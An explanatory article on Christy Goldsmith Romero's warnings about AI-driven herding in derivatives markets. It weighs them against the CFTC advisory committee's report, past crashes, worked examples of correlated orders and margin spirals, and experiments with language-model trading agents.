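# Christy Goldsmith Romero on AI, herding in financial markets and systemic risk

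## What Goldsmith Romero said about AI and herding

Christy Goldsmith Romero is an American lawyer who served from March 2022 to May 2025 on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the five-member body that regulates futures, swaps and other derivatives in the United States. For the previous decade she was Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the watchdog over the government's bailout of banks and carmakers in the 2008 financial crisis. Before that she worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds. At the CFTC she led its work on AI and sponsored its Technology Advisory Committee (TAC), a panel of outside experts that she revived in September 2022.

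A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, oil or a Treasury bond. Farmers, airlines and banks use derivatives to protect themselves against price changes. An airline that fixes the cost of its December fuel in advance, for example, can sell a December ticket at a known price today. Other traders take the opposite side, hoping to profit. Because prices can move a long way before a contract ends, traders put up collateral, and a trader whose position loses value may face a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral. The CFTC oversees the exchanges where derivatives trade, the brokers and dealers, and the clearinghouses that stand between buyers and sellers so that one side's failure does not fall directly on the other.

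Herding means many traders making the same decision at the same time, whether because they copy one another or because they rely on the same model or data. The worry about AI is mostly about shared models, which can lead to herding even when no trader copies another. Concentration risk is the danger that arises when many firms depend on a few AI models, data sources or suppliers. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some firms or in one market spreads and damages the whole financial system. Any of these can occur without the others. Two firms that use the same supplier's model for different purposes may not herd, and herding by sellers may do little harm in a market with enough buyers.

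Across six of her main public appearances on AI between July 2023 and May 2025, Goldsmith Romero mentioned herding only once, and she credited the warning to another regulator. A TAC subcommittee that she had created explained more fully in a report how similar AI models could disturb markets, and she later repeated its findings.

### Her statements in 2023

In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*, delivered at the committee's meeting on 18 July 2023, Goldsmith Romero (2023) said that AI had long been part of financial services and that the new element was generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. She listed its risks as market manipulation, fraud, cyberattacks, bias, disinformation, and the loss of human judgement in jobs that AI might take over, and said the list might not yet be complete. She did not mention herding or unstable markets, although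 Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, had raised herding in a speech the day before.

Four months later, on 16 November, she took up the subject in a speech in Washington to the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups. The speech, *Financial Stability is Foundational for Consumer Protection* (Goldsmith Romero, 2023), was mostly about bank rules and cryptocurrency, with five sentences on AI models and financial stability near the end. She said that the models could bring "great promise and great risk", that "data and assumptions matter", and that concentration is a challenge "given the costs of developing AI". She added that Gensler had warned that "excessive reliance on a few AI models could lead to herd behavior". Finally, she noted that the White House's executive order on AI, issued the month before, discusses the importance of competition.

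The order of those sentences implies an argument that she did not spell out. If AI is expensive to build, few companies will build it, so many trading firms will depend on the same models and may trade alike. Her mention of competition fits this reading, since more developers would give firms more models to choose from. Her remark about data and assumptions may point to another reason models could be similar, since even rival developers' models can behave alike if they are trained on the same data. But she may only have meant that poor data make poor models. She did not give an example, estimate how many firms share a model, or explain how similar trades would lead to a crash.

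Goldsmith Romero made the point about cost and concentration herself, but she credited Gensler with the step from shared models to herding. In July, Fortune (2023) had reported his view that herding would grow worse if a few big technology firms dominated AI, a concern he traced to a paper he had written with Lily Bailey at MIT. Some press reports nevertheless attributed the warning to her. This affects how much support her statement adds, because she was repeating a fellow regulator's concern and offered no separate evidence for it. In the same speech, by contrast, she quoted her own earlier warning about cryptocurrency. In October 2022, a few weeks before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, she had said that undisclosed conflicts of interest in the industry could lead to "cascading losses and contagion risk".

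She named algorithmic trading, trade settlement, margin calls and collateral management as specific areas where AI could affect stability in the CFTC's markets. She said firms using AI in those areas should have strong governance, meaning clear responsibility for deciding whether and how to use it. Margin calls and collateral management determine which firms must find cash and how quickly, so a faulty model used for either could strain firms even if every trading algorithm worked as intended.

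Goldsmith Romero also told the consumer groups that AI could aid breakthroughs in healthcare, climate change, cybersecurity and fraud detection, and she argued for managing its risks so that people could receive those benefits. In July she had suggested that the CFTC might use AI for surveillance and data analysis. Most of these benefits lie outside trading. She did not claim in either speech that AI improves how markets set prices, so she did not have to weigh any such gain against the danger of herding.

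### The lesson of the bailout

The rest of the November speech helps explain why she raised a risk for which she had so little evidence. She began with "Citi Weekend", the days in November 2008 when officials decided to save Citigroup, a decision her office later audited. Citigroup handled more than $3 trillion in transactions a day. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told the auditors that its failure could block access to cash machines and stop many companies from issuing paychecks.

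Timothy Geithner, who became Treasury secretary in 2009, told the same auditors that whether something is systemic "depends too much on the state of the world" when trouble comes. He thought nobody could judge what was systemic before knowing the nature of the shock. A bank or trading practice that looks harmless in a calm year may turn out to be critical in a bad one.

Goldsmith Romero concluded from this that if regulators cannot know in advance which weakness will matter, they should keep the whole structure strong. She repeated a comparison made by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, between weakening the rules and playing Jenga. Removing a block may do no apparent harm, but each removal brings a collapse closer. Her recent example was the failure of several regional banks in 2023. The shock that brought them down differed from that of 2008, but she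 saw the same excessive risk-taking behind both crises. She also saw a failure of risk management in 2023, which she traced to looser capital and liquidity requirements from 2018.

She applied Geithner's remark to the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the crisis, and did not explicitly connect it to AI. She discussed AI in the second half of the speech, as one of the emerging risks she wanted regulators to make firms manage. But the same reasoning justifies preparing for AI-driven herding before anyone has seen it happen, and general protections such as ample capital would help whatever the cause of the shock.

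If nobody can tell beforehand what is systemic, a regulator cannot use this argument to decide whether herding by AI deserves more attention than cyberattacks, climate disasters or changing interest rates, all of which she listed alongside new technologies. Years of quiet markets could not count against the argument either. Judging how likely AI herding is, and how bad it would be, requires a different kind of evidence.

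### The committee's report

In her *Opening Statement* (2024) for the TAC meeting on 8 January 2024, Goldsmith Romero again did not mention herding. She said that nobody could fully know the effect of generative AI on financial markets, but that regulators could begin to consider guardrails. She wanted to hold people and organisations accountable for the AI they design and deploy, and to prevent anyone from "blindly deploying a tool or model" that causes harm. The market danger she discussed was manipulation. She introduced Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who had told the Senate that AI might manipulate markets even when nobody intended it to, and that laws written around human intent could leave a loophole. Manipulation of that kind needs only one misbehaving system, whereas herding can arise among many systems that each work as designed. She mentioned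 financial stability only when discussing digital assets.

The committee held an "AI Day" on 2 May 2024. In her *Opening Statement* (2024), Goldsmith Romero referred to earlier discussions of AI's potential "to harm markets and to undermine confidence and trust in markets", but she did not say how the harm would come about or mention herding. The day's main business was a draft report, *Responsible AI in Financial Markets*, which the committee released that day.

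The report was written by the 13 members of the TAC's Subcommittee on Emerging and Evolving Technologies, not by Goldsmith Romero, as the CFTC committee's report shows. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Todd Smith of the National Futures Association, the derivatives industry's self-regulatory body, led the group. The other members included Wellman, Francesca Rossi of IBM, the Cornell law professor Dan Awrey, Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading, Cantrell Dumas of Better Markets, and Todd Conklin, the Treasury's chief AI officer. A CFTC press release (2024) includes the usual caution that the views of its advisory committees do not necessarily reflect those of the Commission, its staff or the US government, so the report is not a finding by the CFTC.

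The subcommittee went further than Goldsmith Romero on concentration. It was concerned with foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. It pointed out that the most widely deployed of these rely on a small number of deep learning architectures, the basic designs of their networks, and that relatively few firms build and deploy such models at scale. A trading firm could therefore change supplier and still get a model of much the same design.

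They described two ways in which dependence on a few suppliers could cause harm. First, if a major AI vendor's service fails, its customers may be unable to carry on business, manage their risks or meet regulatory requirements. Second, even without a failure, firms that deploy similar models in the same market may create what the subcommittee called procyclicality, behaviour that strengthens a market move already under way, such as selling because prices have fallen. According to a table of risks at the end of the CFTC committee's report, widespread use of a few similar AI tools or data sources could contribute to "correlated trading strategies and the convergence of industry ...". This could in turn "trigger or amplify market disruptions" and lead to financial instability.

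That is the herding argument without the word "herding", and it is broader than the sentence Goldsmith Romero had taken from Gensler. It covers shared data as well as shared models. It also covers industry practices, so it could apply to firms that manage risk the same way even if their trading strategies differ.

The subcommittee listed other ways AI could cause instability that do not depend on firms acting alike. Wrong output from an AI system could cause sudden, heavy losses at one firm or across a market. The subcommittee's example was a flash crash, a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours, as in US markets in May 2010. It also warned that automated trading can become self-reinforcing in disorderly markets, especially where exchanges or brokers lack suitable circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Firms using generative AI,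 it added, might not fully understand or control their own trading strategies and risk management. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings the main US financial regulators together, had already said that users of some generative models may not know which sources the output is based on.

These findings rest on expert judgement. The entry on procyclicality says that similar tools "could" contribute to correlated trading, but the report neither measures how alike firms' models are nor estimates how likely a disruption would be. It says it was difficult to write partly because of a lack of direct knowledge about which CFTC-registered firms use AI. Even when firms disclose that they use it, the type of AI is not always clear. Without that information, nobody can tell how many firms in a given market rely on the same model, and the concern about herding depends on that number.

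### Her statements after the report

On 10 December 2024, Goldsmith Romero repeated the risk findings in her *Opening Statement* (2024) for a meeting of the CFTC's Market Risk Advisory Committee. She cited the concern about a small number of architectures and developers, the risk of procyclicality from "multiple firms deploying similar AI models in the same market", the dependence on a few AI firms, and the possibility of a flash crash. The statement is the closest she came to setting out the danger in full. A footnote attributes the findings to the TAC report and adds that nobody presented them at the meeting.

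The wording of the December statement suggests that she or her staff worked from the May 2024 press release. The subcommittee's report describes AI errors "causing" sudden losses, but the press release and the statement both describe errors "caused by" such losses, which reverses cause and effect. Both also refer to a heightened risk of "market stability" where the report has "instability". These are slips, and the report gives the intended meaning. More importantly, the December statement leaves out the explanation of correlated trading given in the table of risks, so it identifies similar models in one market as a risk without explaining why.

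Goldsmith Romero endorsed the committee's findings and said regulators and firms should take its work seriously, given its members' decades of experience with AI. But the findings she singled out concerned responsible AI practices, the role of humans, governance, data and risk management. She also described the opportunities again: managing risk, detecting fraud, testing trading strategies on past data, and spotting unusual transactions as they happen. These were more closely related to the business of markets than the ones she had named in 2023.

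Goldsmith Romero gave her farewell speech on 27 May 2025, days before she left office. The Brookings Institution's transcript, *The Future of Financial Services Regulation*, wrongly gives a date in March 2023 on its title page. She said she was proudest that derivatives markets had worked well during her term. She urged the new administration, which was pursuing deregulation, not to remove the "load bearing resilience" that reforms since 2008 had built into those markets. This was the same argument she had made in November 2023, but without the comparison to a Jenga tower.

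When AI came up in the questions afterwards, Goldsmith Romero recalled asking the experts on her committee what the CFTC should worry about. They told her that AI had been in financial markets for years and that the CFTC should watch how it evolved. She described their advice on governance and risk management. She also said that she would have liked to do a lot more on AI, which she thought was about to "explode", mostly in a good way. She did not mention herding, correlated trading or reliance on a few models.

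Aaron Klein, the Brookings fellow interviewing her, then asked for the three biggest challenges facing the CFTC over the next five years. She named the rise of retail customers, geopolitical uncertainty and climate change, but not AI. She also spoke of the need for liquidity in the market for Treasury bonds, which many traders use as collateral. Her example of systemic risk in that session was cryptocurrency, if it grew very large and became closely tied to traditional finance, which she did not expect.

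One answer in a live interview is weak evidence of her priorities, especially since she had just spoken about AI at some length. But it is consistent with the rest of the record, in which she mentions herding briefly and cites others on it. She left the CFTC to join the faculty of Georgetown Law School and said she would continue to share her views. Any remarks she has made about AI and herding since then have not been prominent.

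## How similar AI models could destabilise a market

In November 2023, Goldsmith Romero repeated the warning that similar AI models could destabilise a market, but a market-wide shock would need several things to happen in turn. AI must cost so much to build that few models exist. Trading firms must depend on the same models, data or suppliers so heavily that their buy or sell signals coincide. Their orders must then outweigh everyone else's, so that prices move sharply and the traders who normally take the other side withdraw. If prices are falling and margin calls force more selling, they fall further, and losses may spread to firms and markets not involved in the original trades.

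Goldsmith Romero described only the start of this sequence. Much of the rest comes from the committee's report and Gensler's 2023 speech to the National Press Club in Washington, *Isaac Newton to AI*. Neither explains how margin calls could turn a fall in prices into forced selling. That step comes from economics, especially Khandani and Lo's study of hedge fund losses, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007).

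| Step | Who states it |
|---|---|
| AI costs so much to build that few models exist | Goldsmith Romero and Gensler; the CFTC committee notes the small number of developers but not the cost |
| Trading firms share models, data or suppliers | The CFTC committee and Gensler |
| Their signals coincide | Gensler, whom Goldsmith Romero cites |
| Orders pile up on one side | The CFTC committee, as "correlated trading strategies" |
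| Prices jump and buyers withdraw | The CFTC committee on disrupted markets; Khandani and Lo on the loss of buyers |
| Margin calls force more selling | Khandani and Lo |
| Losses spread | Gensler and the CFTC committee in general terms; Khandani and Lo in detail |

### Why Gensler expected a monoculture

Goldsmith Romero expected concentration because of cost. Gensler added a reason that would apply even if costs fell. Companies build applications on top of a base model, and their use of it produces data that help its developer improve it. The improved model attracts more applications, which produce more data. Gensler thought this cycle, together with AI's need for large amounts of data and computing power, could leave one platform or a handful in control.

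Gensler said firms in financial markets might make similar decisions because they were getting "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". A data aggregator collects data and resells it to many firms. He said this herding could encourage monocultures, a term from farming, where a region that plants a single variety of crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. He added that existing guidance on model risk mostly deals with one firm at a time. A firm could test its model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the danger depends on how many other firms use it.

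Gensler and Bailey (2020) made a fuller version of the argument before ChatGPT was released. *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* examined how deep learning, which finds patterns in data using many-layered networks, could make the financial system more fragile. It described five routes, which Vereckey summarised in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*. The first is shared data. Gensler and Bailey expected models built on the same datasets to make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep", and gave Google's dominance of traffic data as an example of how an industry settles on one source. On model design, they cited the financial sector's heavy reliance on three credit rating agencies to judge complex mortgage-related debt before 2008. Models at different firms might also coordinate and arrive at the same strategy.

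The other two routes start outside the big trading firms. Lightly regulated start-ups may adopt deep learning faster than banks and draw business away from more closely supervised firms. Customers may also herd if many take investment advice from similar chatbots. Fortune (2023) reported that Gensler contrasted this with the meme-stock craze, in which small investors bid up a few fashionable shares. Those investors are only a small part of the market, and bad advice from AI could affect many more people.

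Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quoted Gensler and Bailey as finding that deep learning "is likely to increase systemic risks". In his speech, Gensler said only that AI "may" heighten fragility. Both claims rest on reasoning about how the technology would spread. Daniel (2023), in *The SEC chief sees A.I. creating 'conflicts of interest'*, cited a 2001 study by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier, which found that herding helps to explain stock market crashes. This supports the claim that herding contributes to crashes, but not the claim that AI leads to herding.

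*SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, an opinion article in Institutional Investor, disputed the second link. It argued that a monoculture is unlikely because fund managers make different choices about how to train a model, how fast it learns and how often to retrain it. But it also argued that Gensler's fears were nothing new, because traditional quantitative managers already use the same types of data. These points are in tension, because managers who design their own models but rely on common data may still make similar trades, as apparently happened in August 2007.

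Even firms that use different language models may end up making similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models that choose among them at random will agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike when models shared an architecture or a provider, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. More competition among AI developers might therefore vary trading signals less than one would hope. None of these tasks involved trading, though, and a trading firm may have private data that its rivals lack.

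Firms could also sell at the same time even if their AI systems had nothing in common. In *AI and financial stability*, the economist Jon Danielsson (2025) lists monoculture as one of four channels through which AI could threaten the financial system, and separately lists strategic complementarities, situations in which an action is more rewarding when others take it too. If a fall in prices looks likely, each trader gains by selling before the rest, so quite different AI systems could all learn to sell early.

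### How correlation adds up across firms

A worked example shows how much it matters whether orders coincide. It is an illustration, and neither Goldsmith Romero nor the committee used it. Suppose N firms trade the same futures contract. Each firm's daily order averages zero, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative, and has variance s². The correlation between any two firms' orders is r, which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of all the orders added together is then:

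N·s²·(1 + (N − 1)·r)

Each firm adds s² to the variance of the combined orders, plus r·s² for each of the other N − 1 firms. The square root of this variance is the standard deviation, which measures the typical gap between buying and selling. The table below shows the results for 100 firms with s equal to 1. Its last column assumes that orders follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation between firms (r) | Standard deviation of total orders | Chance that net sales reach 50 on a given day |
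|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.1 | 33 | 6.5% |
| 0.3 | 55 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 31% |

Firms do not need identical models for this to matter. A correlation of 0.1 more than triples the typical imbalance, and days of heavy net selling, which are practically impossible when orders are unrelated, happen more than once a month. Adding more firms does not help much either. When r is 0.3, the imbalance per firm levels off at about 0.55 as firms join, instead of shrinking towards zero as it does when orders are unrelated.

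The correlation here is between firms' orders, and firms that share a model may still trade differently. The effect of their orders also depends on the size of the market. Goldsmith Romero noted in December 2024 that futures on US Treasury bonds trade an average of $750 billion a day. Sales that would overwhelm a small commodity market would have little effect there. When firms sell together on a correct signal, the price reaches its proper level sooner. Their selling does harm when they share a mistake or sell faster than anyone is willing to buy.

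### How margin calls add to a fall

Derivatives are sensitive to one-sided selling because traders put up only a small part of a contract's value. Suppose a trader backs a $1 million futures position with $50,000 of collateral. A 2% fall costs $20,000, or 40% of the collateral. Futures markets settle gains and losses at least daily, so the trader must find that money quickly or sell. An investor who bought $1 million of shares without borrowing has the same loss on paper but does not have to pay anything. The trader on the other side of the contract gains $20,000 but does not have to buy anything with it, so the gain may not lead to buying that offsets the forced sale.

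Suppose every 1% fall in the price forces sales that push it down by a further k%. A first fall of x leads to a second of kx, a third of k²x, and so on. If k is below 1, the falls add up to x/(1 − k), so a first fall of 2% leads to a total fall of 4% when k is 0.5 and 20% when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the selling continues until new buyers arrive, the exchange halts trading, or the indebted traders have nothing left to sell.

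The value of k depends on how much traders must sell for each 1% fall and how far their sales move the price. Similar models could increase forced sales, since firms with the same position receive margin calls at the same time. Those sales move the price further when buyers withdraw. If a 1% fall forces $1 billion of sales, and those sales lower the price by 0.5%, k is 0.5. If buyers then pull back and the same sales lower the price by 0.9%, k rises to 0.9 and the total fall is five times as large. In practice k would not stay constant, because firms with spare cash can meet a small margin call without selling. The loop may therefore be absent in ordinary weeks and appear suddenly after a large fall.

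The CFTC committee's report comes close to describing this loop. Its risk table lists both correlated trading strategies and automated trading that feeds on itself, but does not connect them. The table lists procyclicality only as a risk of using AI for trading and investment. The risks the report names for using AI to adjust margin models include bad data, false output, dependence on suppliers, bias and unexplained decisions. Yet if many firms' AI systems raised collateral requirements at once, they could force traders to sell even if those traders' own models had nothing in common.

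Clearinghouses limit one way that losses spread, and Goldsmith Romero credited central clearing with reducing systemic risk. She said Treasury futures had remained resilient during stress in the Treasury market a few years earlier. But clearinghouses protect traders from each other's defaults partly by collecting margin, and having to pay it can force some traders to sell.

Economists think the severity of the damage depends on more than the models. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists correlated positions among the common worries about AI, but argues for focusing on the few basic weaknesses behind those worries. The policy note *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* names five: common exposures, leverage, interconnected firms, irreplaceable firms, and liquidity mismatches, where debts fall due faster than a firm can sell its assets. Similar AI models would add to common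 exposures. Regulators know little about which models firms use, but they can monitor leverage and liquidity without that information.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two past episodes show parts of this sequence in real markets, though neither involved today's AI. In an interview with EconoFact (2026), Gensler dated the heavy use of machine learning in trading to the 2010s, although the CFTC committee saw it gaining ground in high-frequency trading from the 2000s. Goldsmith Romero cited neither episode in her statements on AI in 2023 and 2024. The committee used "flash crash" as a general term in its discussion of risks, without naming the 2010 crash. It did name the 2012 accident at Knight Capital, which began with one firm's faulty software.

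On 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Chilton (2010) described these conditions in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner. One institution then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. E-Minis are CFTC-regulated futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished within 20 minutes.

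High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales. The algorithm sold faster as volume rose, according to CNNMoney's (2010) account of the official report. Its rule made sense if high volume meant plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders quickly resell what they have just bought. Buyers became scarce in the futures market and then in individual shares. Chilton said that arbitragers, who trade on price gaps between markets, moved to other venues and spread the disruption within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the index recovered to close 348 points down.

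Gensler knew the episode well, since he chaired the CFTC at the time. *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro* (Gensler and Schapiro, 2010) introduced the joint report by their staffs. CME, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, objected to the report's emphasis on one seller. In a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME said the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. It also said the market's mood was evident well before the orders arrived.

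On either account, the crash did not start with many firms following the same strategy, so it is better evidence for the later steps. It shows how quickly buyers can disappear and how trouble in futures can spread to shares. It also shows that selling can trigger more selling without margin calls, through a simple rule tied to trading volume. Because prices recovered quickly, margin calls had less time to do damage than in a slide lasting several days.

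### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Shared strategies were central to the hedge fund losses of August 2007. In the week of 6 August, funds that used statistical models to buy some shares and bet against others suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large portfolios had been sold quickly, probably by a fund or trading desk that ran several strategies, and possibly because of a margin call. The sales would have lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. The seller also had to buy shares to close its bets against them, which would have raised prices that similar funds needed to fall. Those funds then cut their own positions, which spread the losses further. Several fund managers collapsed, and many others had double-digit losses.

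There was no major market news to explain the cascade. Khandani and Lo, quoted in CFO, took this as a sign of "less liquidity, and more commonality" among the funds. Funds that choose shares using the same standard measures, such as a company's book value relative to its market price, will tend to own the same ones. This can happen without a common supplier, which makes 2007 a closer parallel than 2010 to the worry about AI models trained on the same data. Lo also blamed the growth of funds that run many strategies, since a loss in one can lead them to cut back in others. In August 1998, by contrast, the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had not affected funds of this type.

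Borrowing made the losses worse. According to *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, LeCompte's summary of an early draft of the study, returns declined as money poured into these strategies between 1995 and 2007, and by 2007 the leverage they required had grown 4.5 times. The losses that August were 11 to 12 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, losses that large should never happen in the life of a market, which suggests that estimates based on calmer periods had badly understated how closely the funds would move together. Similarly, in the 100-firm example, net sales of 50 are a five-standard-deviation event for someone who assumes the firms are independent, but less than one standard deviation if r is really 0.3.

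Khandani and Lo worked from hedge fund data and a simulated trading strategy, so the forced sale was a hypothesis. In their follow-up study, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, they added transaction records and found signs of two separate sell-offs. The first lasted 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, and the second ran from the opening of trading on 6 August until 1 p.m. They also simulated a market maker, a trader that earns money by standing ready to buy and sell. It lost heavily that week but made money before and after. They attributed this pattern to funds cutting their borrowing across the market and to market makers suddenly withdrawing their capital from 8 August.

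## Whether AI traders herd in practice

The funds that lost money together in August 2007 had apparently bought similar shares without copying one another. Researchers can now test whether AI traders do the same by letting language models trade in simulated markets. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026, after Goldsmith Romero's main statements, and they use "herding" in two senses. Many economists say a trader herds only when it ignores private information to follow the crowd. The warning Goldsmith Romero took from Gensler is broader and covers any traders that act alike because their models are alike.

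### Copying other traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London had traded a single asset. They replaced the professionals with four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played four sessions, and all eight traders in a session ran on the same model. The asset was worth either 0 or 100. Every trader had a private signal that was right 70% of the time, could see earlier trades, and chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The table averages the results across the four models.

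| Setting | Behaviour | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price reacts fully to each trade | Follows own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Price reacts fully to each trade | Buys (or sells) whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Price reacts weakly to each trade | Follows own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Price reacts weakly to each trade | Buys (or sells) whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The AI agents never followed the herd in either setting. When they did ignore their signals, they traded against the majority.

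In the second setting, traders could often have profited by joining the herd. The price was set as if there were only a 15% chance of news about the asset, so it moved little after each trade, but the traders knew that there was news. Under the experiment's formulas, two purchases in a row raise the price from 50 to 58, but a trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at about 69 and buy. Chances to profit by herding arose in 37% of decisions, and the agents took none. In most cases they had calculated a value from their own signal alone.

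Hansen and Lee then told the agents when herding was the best choice. In the second setting, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would tune its AI for profit, so these agents may be a better guide to how AI would trade. But nobody in a real market could tell an agent when following the crowd is profitable.

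Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI advice might mean fewer bubbles. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the study at a conference held by the Dallas Fed and a Latin American central banking association, noted that neither step in the usual worry is certain, since AI could increase or reduce herding and herding could help or harm stability.

### Trading alike without copying

Less copying among traders does not necessarily make their trades less correlated. Suppose two traders each follow a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, and neither looks at the other's trades. They make the same trade 58% of the time, since both are right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, and the correlation between their orders is 0.16. If they share one signal, they make the same trade every time and the correlation is 1, though neither copies the other. Eight traders with separate signals are all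 wrong about once in 15,000 rounds, while eight who share a signal are all wrong in 30% of rounds. Hansen and Lee's measure would record no herding in either case.

Their experiment gave each agent its own signal, so it built in the variety that Goldsmith Romero feared markets would lose. They acknowledged that reliance on one model is a relevant concern but left it for others to study. One of their variations still shows how a shared model can produce a shared mistake. They reversed the usual colours, making red the good signal and green the bad one. Claude 3.5 agents then made the wrong decision every time, selling on good news and buying on bad, although the instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 handled the change. A market that relied only on the older model would have moved in the wrong direction, whereas a mixture of models would have diluted the error.

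Henning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, tested LLM agents in a type of market where human participants usually produce bubbles and crashes. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), each single-model market had 20 copies of one model, with the same prompt and no knowledge of whom they were trading with. Prices generally stayed near the asset's real value, but the agents finished with more similar portfolios than people do, a sign of less varied strategies. The agents could work out the asset's value from the expected dividends and interest rate, which they knew, so when they agreed in this market, they were mostly agreeing on the correct value.

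However, traders that use the same model do not necessarily take the same side. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, ran simulated stock markets with about eight agents for 15 to 20 rounds. All used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but their instructions differed. Some, for example, looked for undervalued assets, while others followed price trends. The agents kept to their instructions even when this lost them money. When a share worth $28 opened at $14, its price rose towards $28, but when it opened at $56, the price stayed far too high for all 15 rounds. Two of the eight agents in the $56 market had instructions to believe that the share was undervalued, which may partly explain the bubble. Lopez-Lira warned that similar models given similar prompts could make correlated trades, but did not measure the correlation.

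In November 2025, Lopez-Lira presented a version of the simulation with social media added. Two "influencer" agents talked the price up to 10% above its value, then talked it down again, all within five rounds. Four of the nine agents had the role of herd followers, so the simulation illustrates what herding can do to a price but provides little evidence about whether language models herd unprompted.

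Differences in information, like differences in instructions, can make agents trade differently. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song tested agents that look up documents before they trade. The agents saw the same market data and could not communicate. As the share of documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. In the earlier example of 100 firms, that would increase the typical gap between buying and selling from 22 to 64. The agents' profits did not consistently improve. Song used past cryptocurrency prices, so the experiment could not show how the agents' own trades would have moved the market. The results still support Gensler's view that a common data supplier could make firms trade alike.

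Opinions from human analysts can have a similar effect. *Fin-Bias* (2026) compared models' investment decisions with analysts' ratings. Commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude agreed with the analysts most of the time even when the reports they were given omitted the rating, with average scores from the mid-80s to the low 90s out of 100. When the reports included the rating, many models averaged above 90. Some of this agreement may come from the text of the reports, which can hint at the rating. But if many firms feed the same analysts' reports to their models, one analyst's mistake could still affect them all.

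### More capable models

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, came closest to testing the warning. Andrew Lo, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the studies of August 2007. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, ran each scenario five times, and averaged the answers. Any sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's value, and such agreement helps the market. They therefore removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the remaining parts were correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models.

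The more capable the two models in a pair were on general tests, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference. As in the example of 100 firms, adding more models does not average away the part they share. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance of one model's remaining behaviour at 0.021. Averaging over more such models would not reduce it below about 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between models.

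These estimates are less firm than they look, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent observations. Averaging five answers also removes random variation that would make individual trades less alike. The remaining behaviour includes both mistakes and reasonable reactions to price trends or analysts' views. But the finding about providers fits Kim and colleagues' result, and is a further reason to doubt that competition among AI developers would make trading more varied.

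It is still uncertain why models from rival companies converge. Ross and colleagues suggest that their training data overlaps, or that training methods push every model towards answers people like. Models may also learn the same human habits from the data. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that AI agents in a simulated market were more likely to sell an asset if it had risen in value since they bought it. This is the disposition effect, a well-known bias among human investors. If many models have learned this bias, a price rise could prompt them all to sell.

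Ross and colleagues also simulated markets, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model. In each market, AI agents all running on the same model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the agents had accurate information, acting alike was an advantage, because prices tracked the value more closely as agents replaced noise traders.

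Every agent then received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market consisting only of AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. With neutral comments, every order had pushed the price towards the true value. With the false ones, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, therefore did worse than chance.

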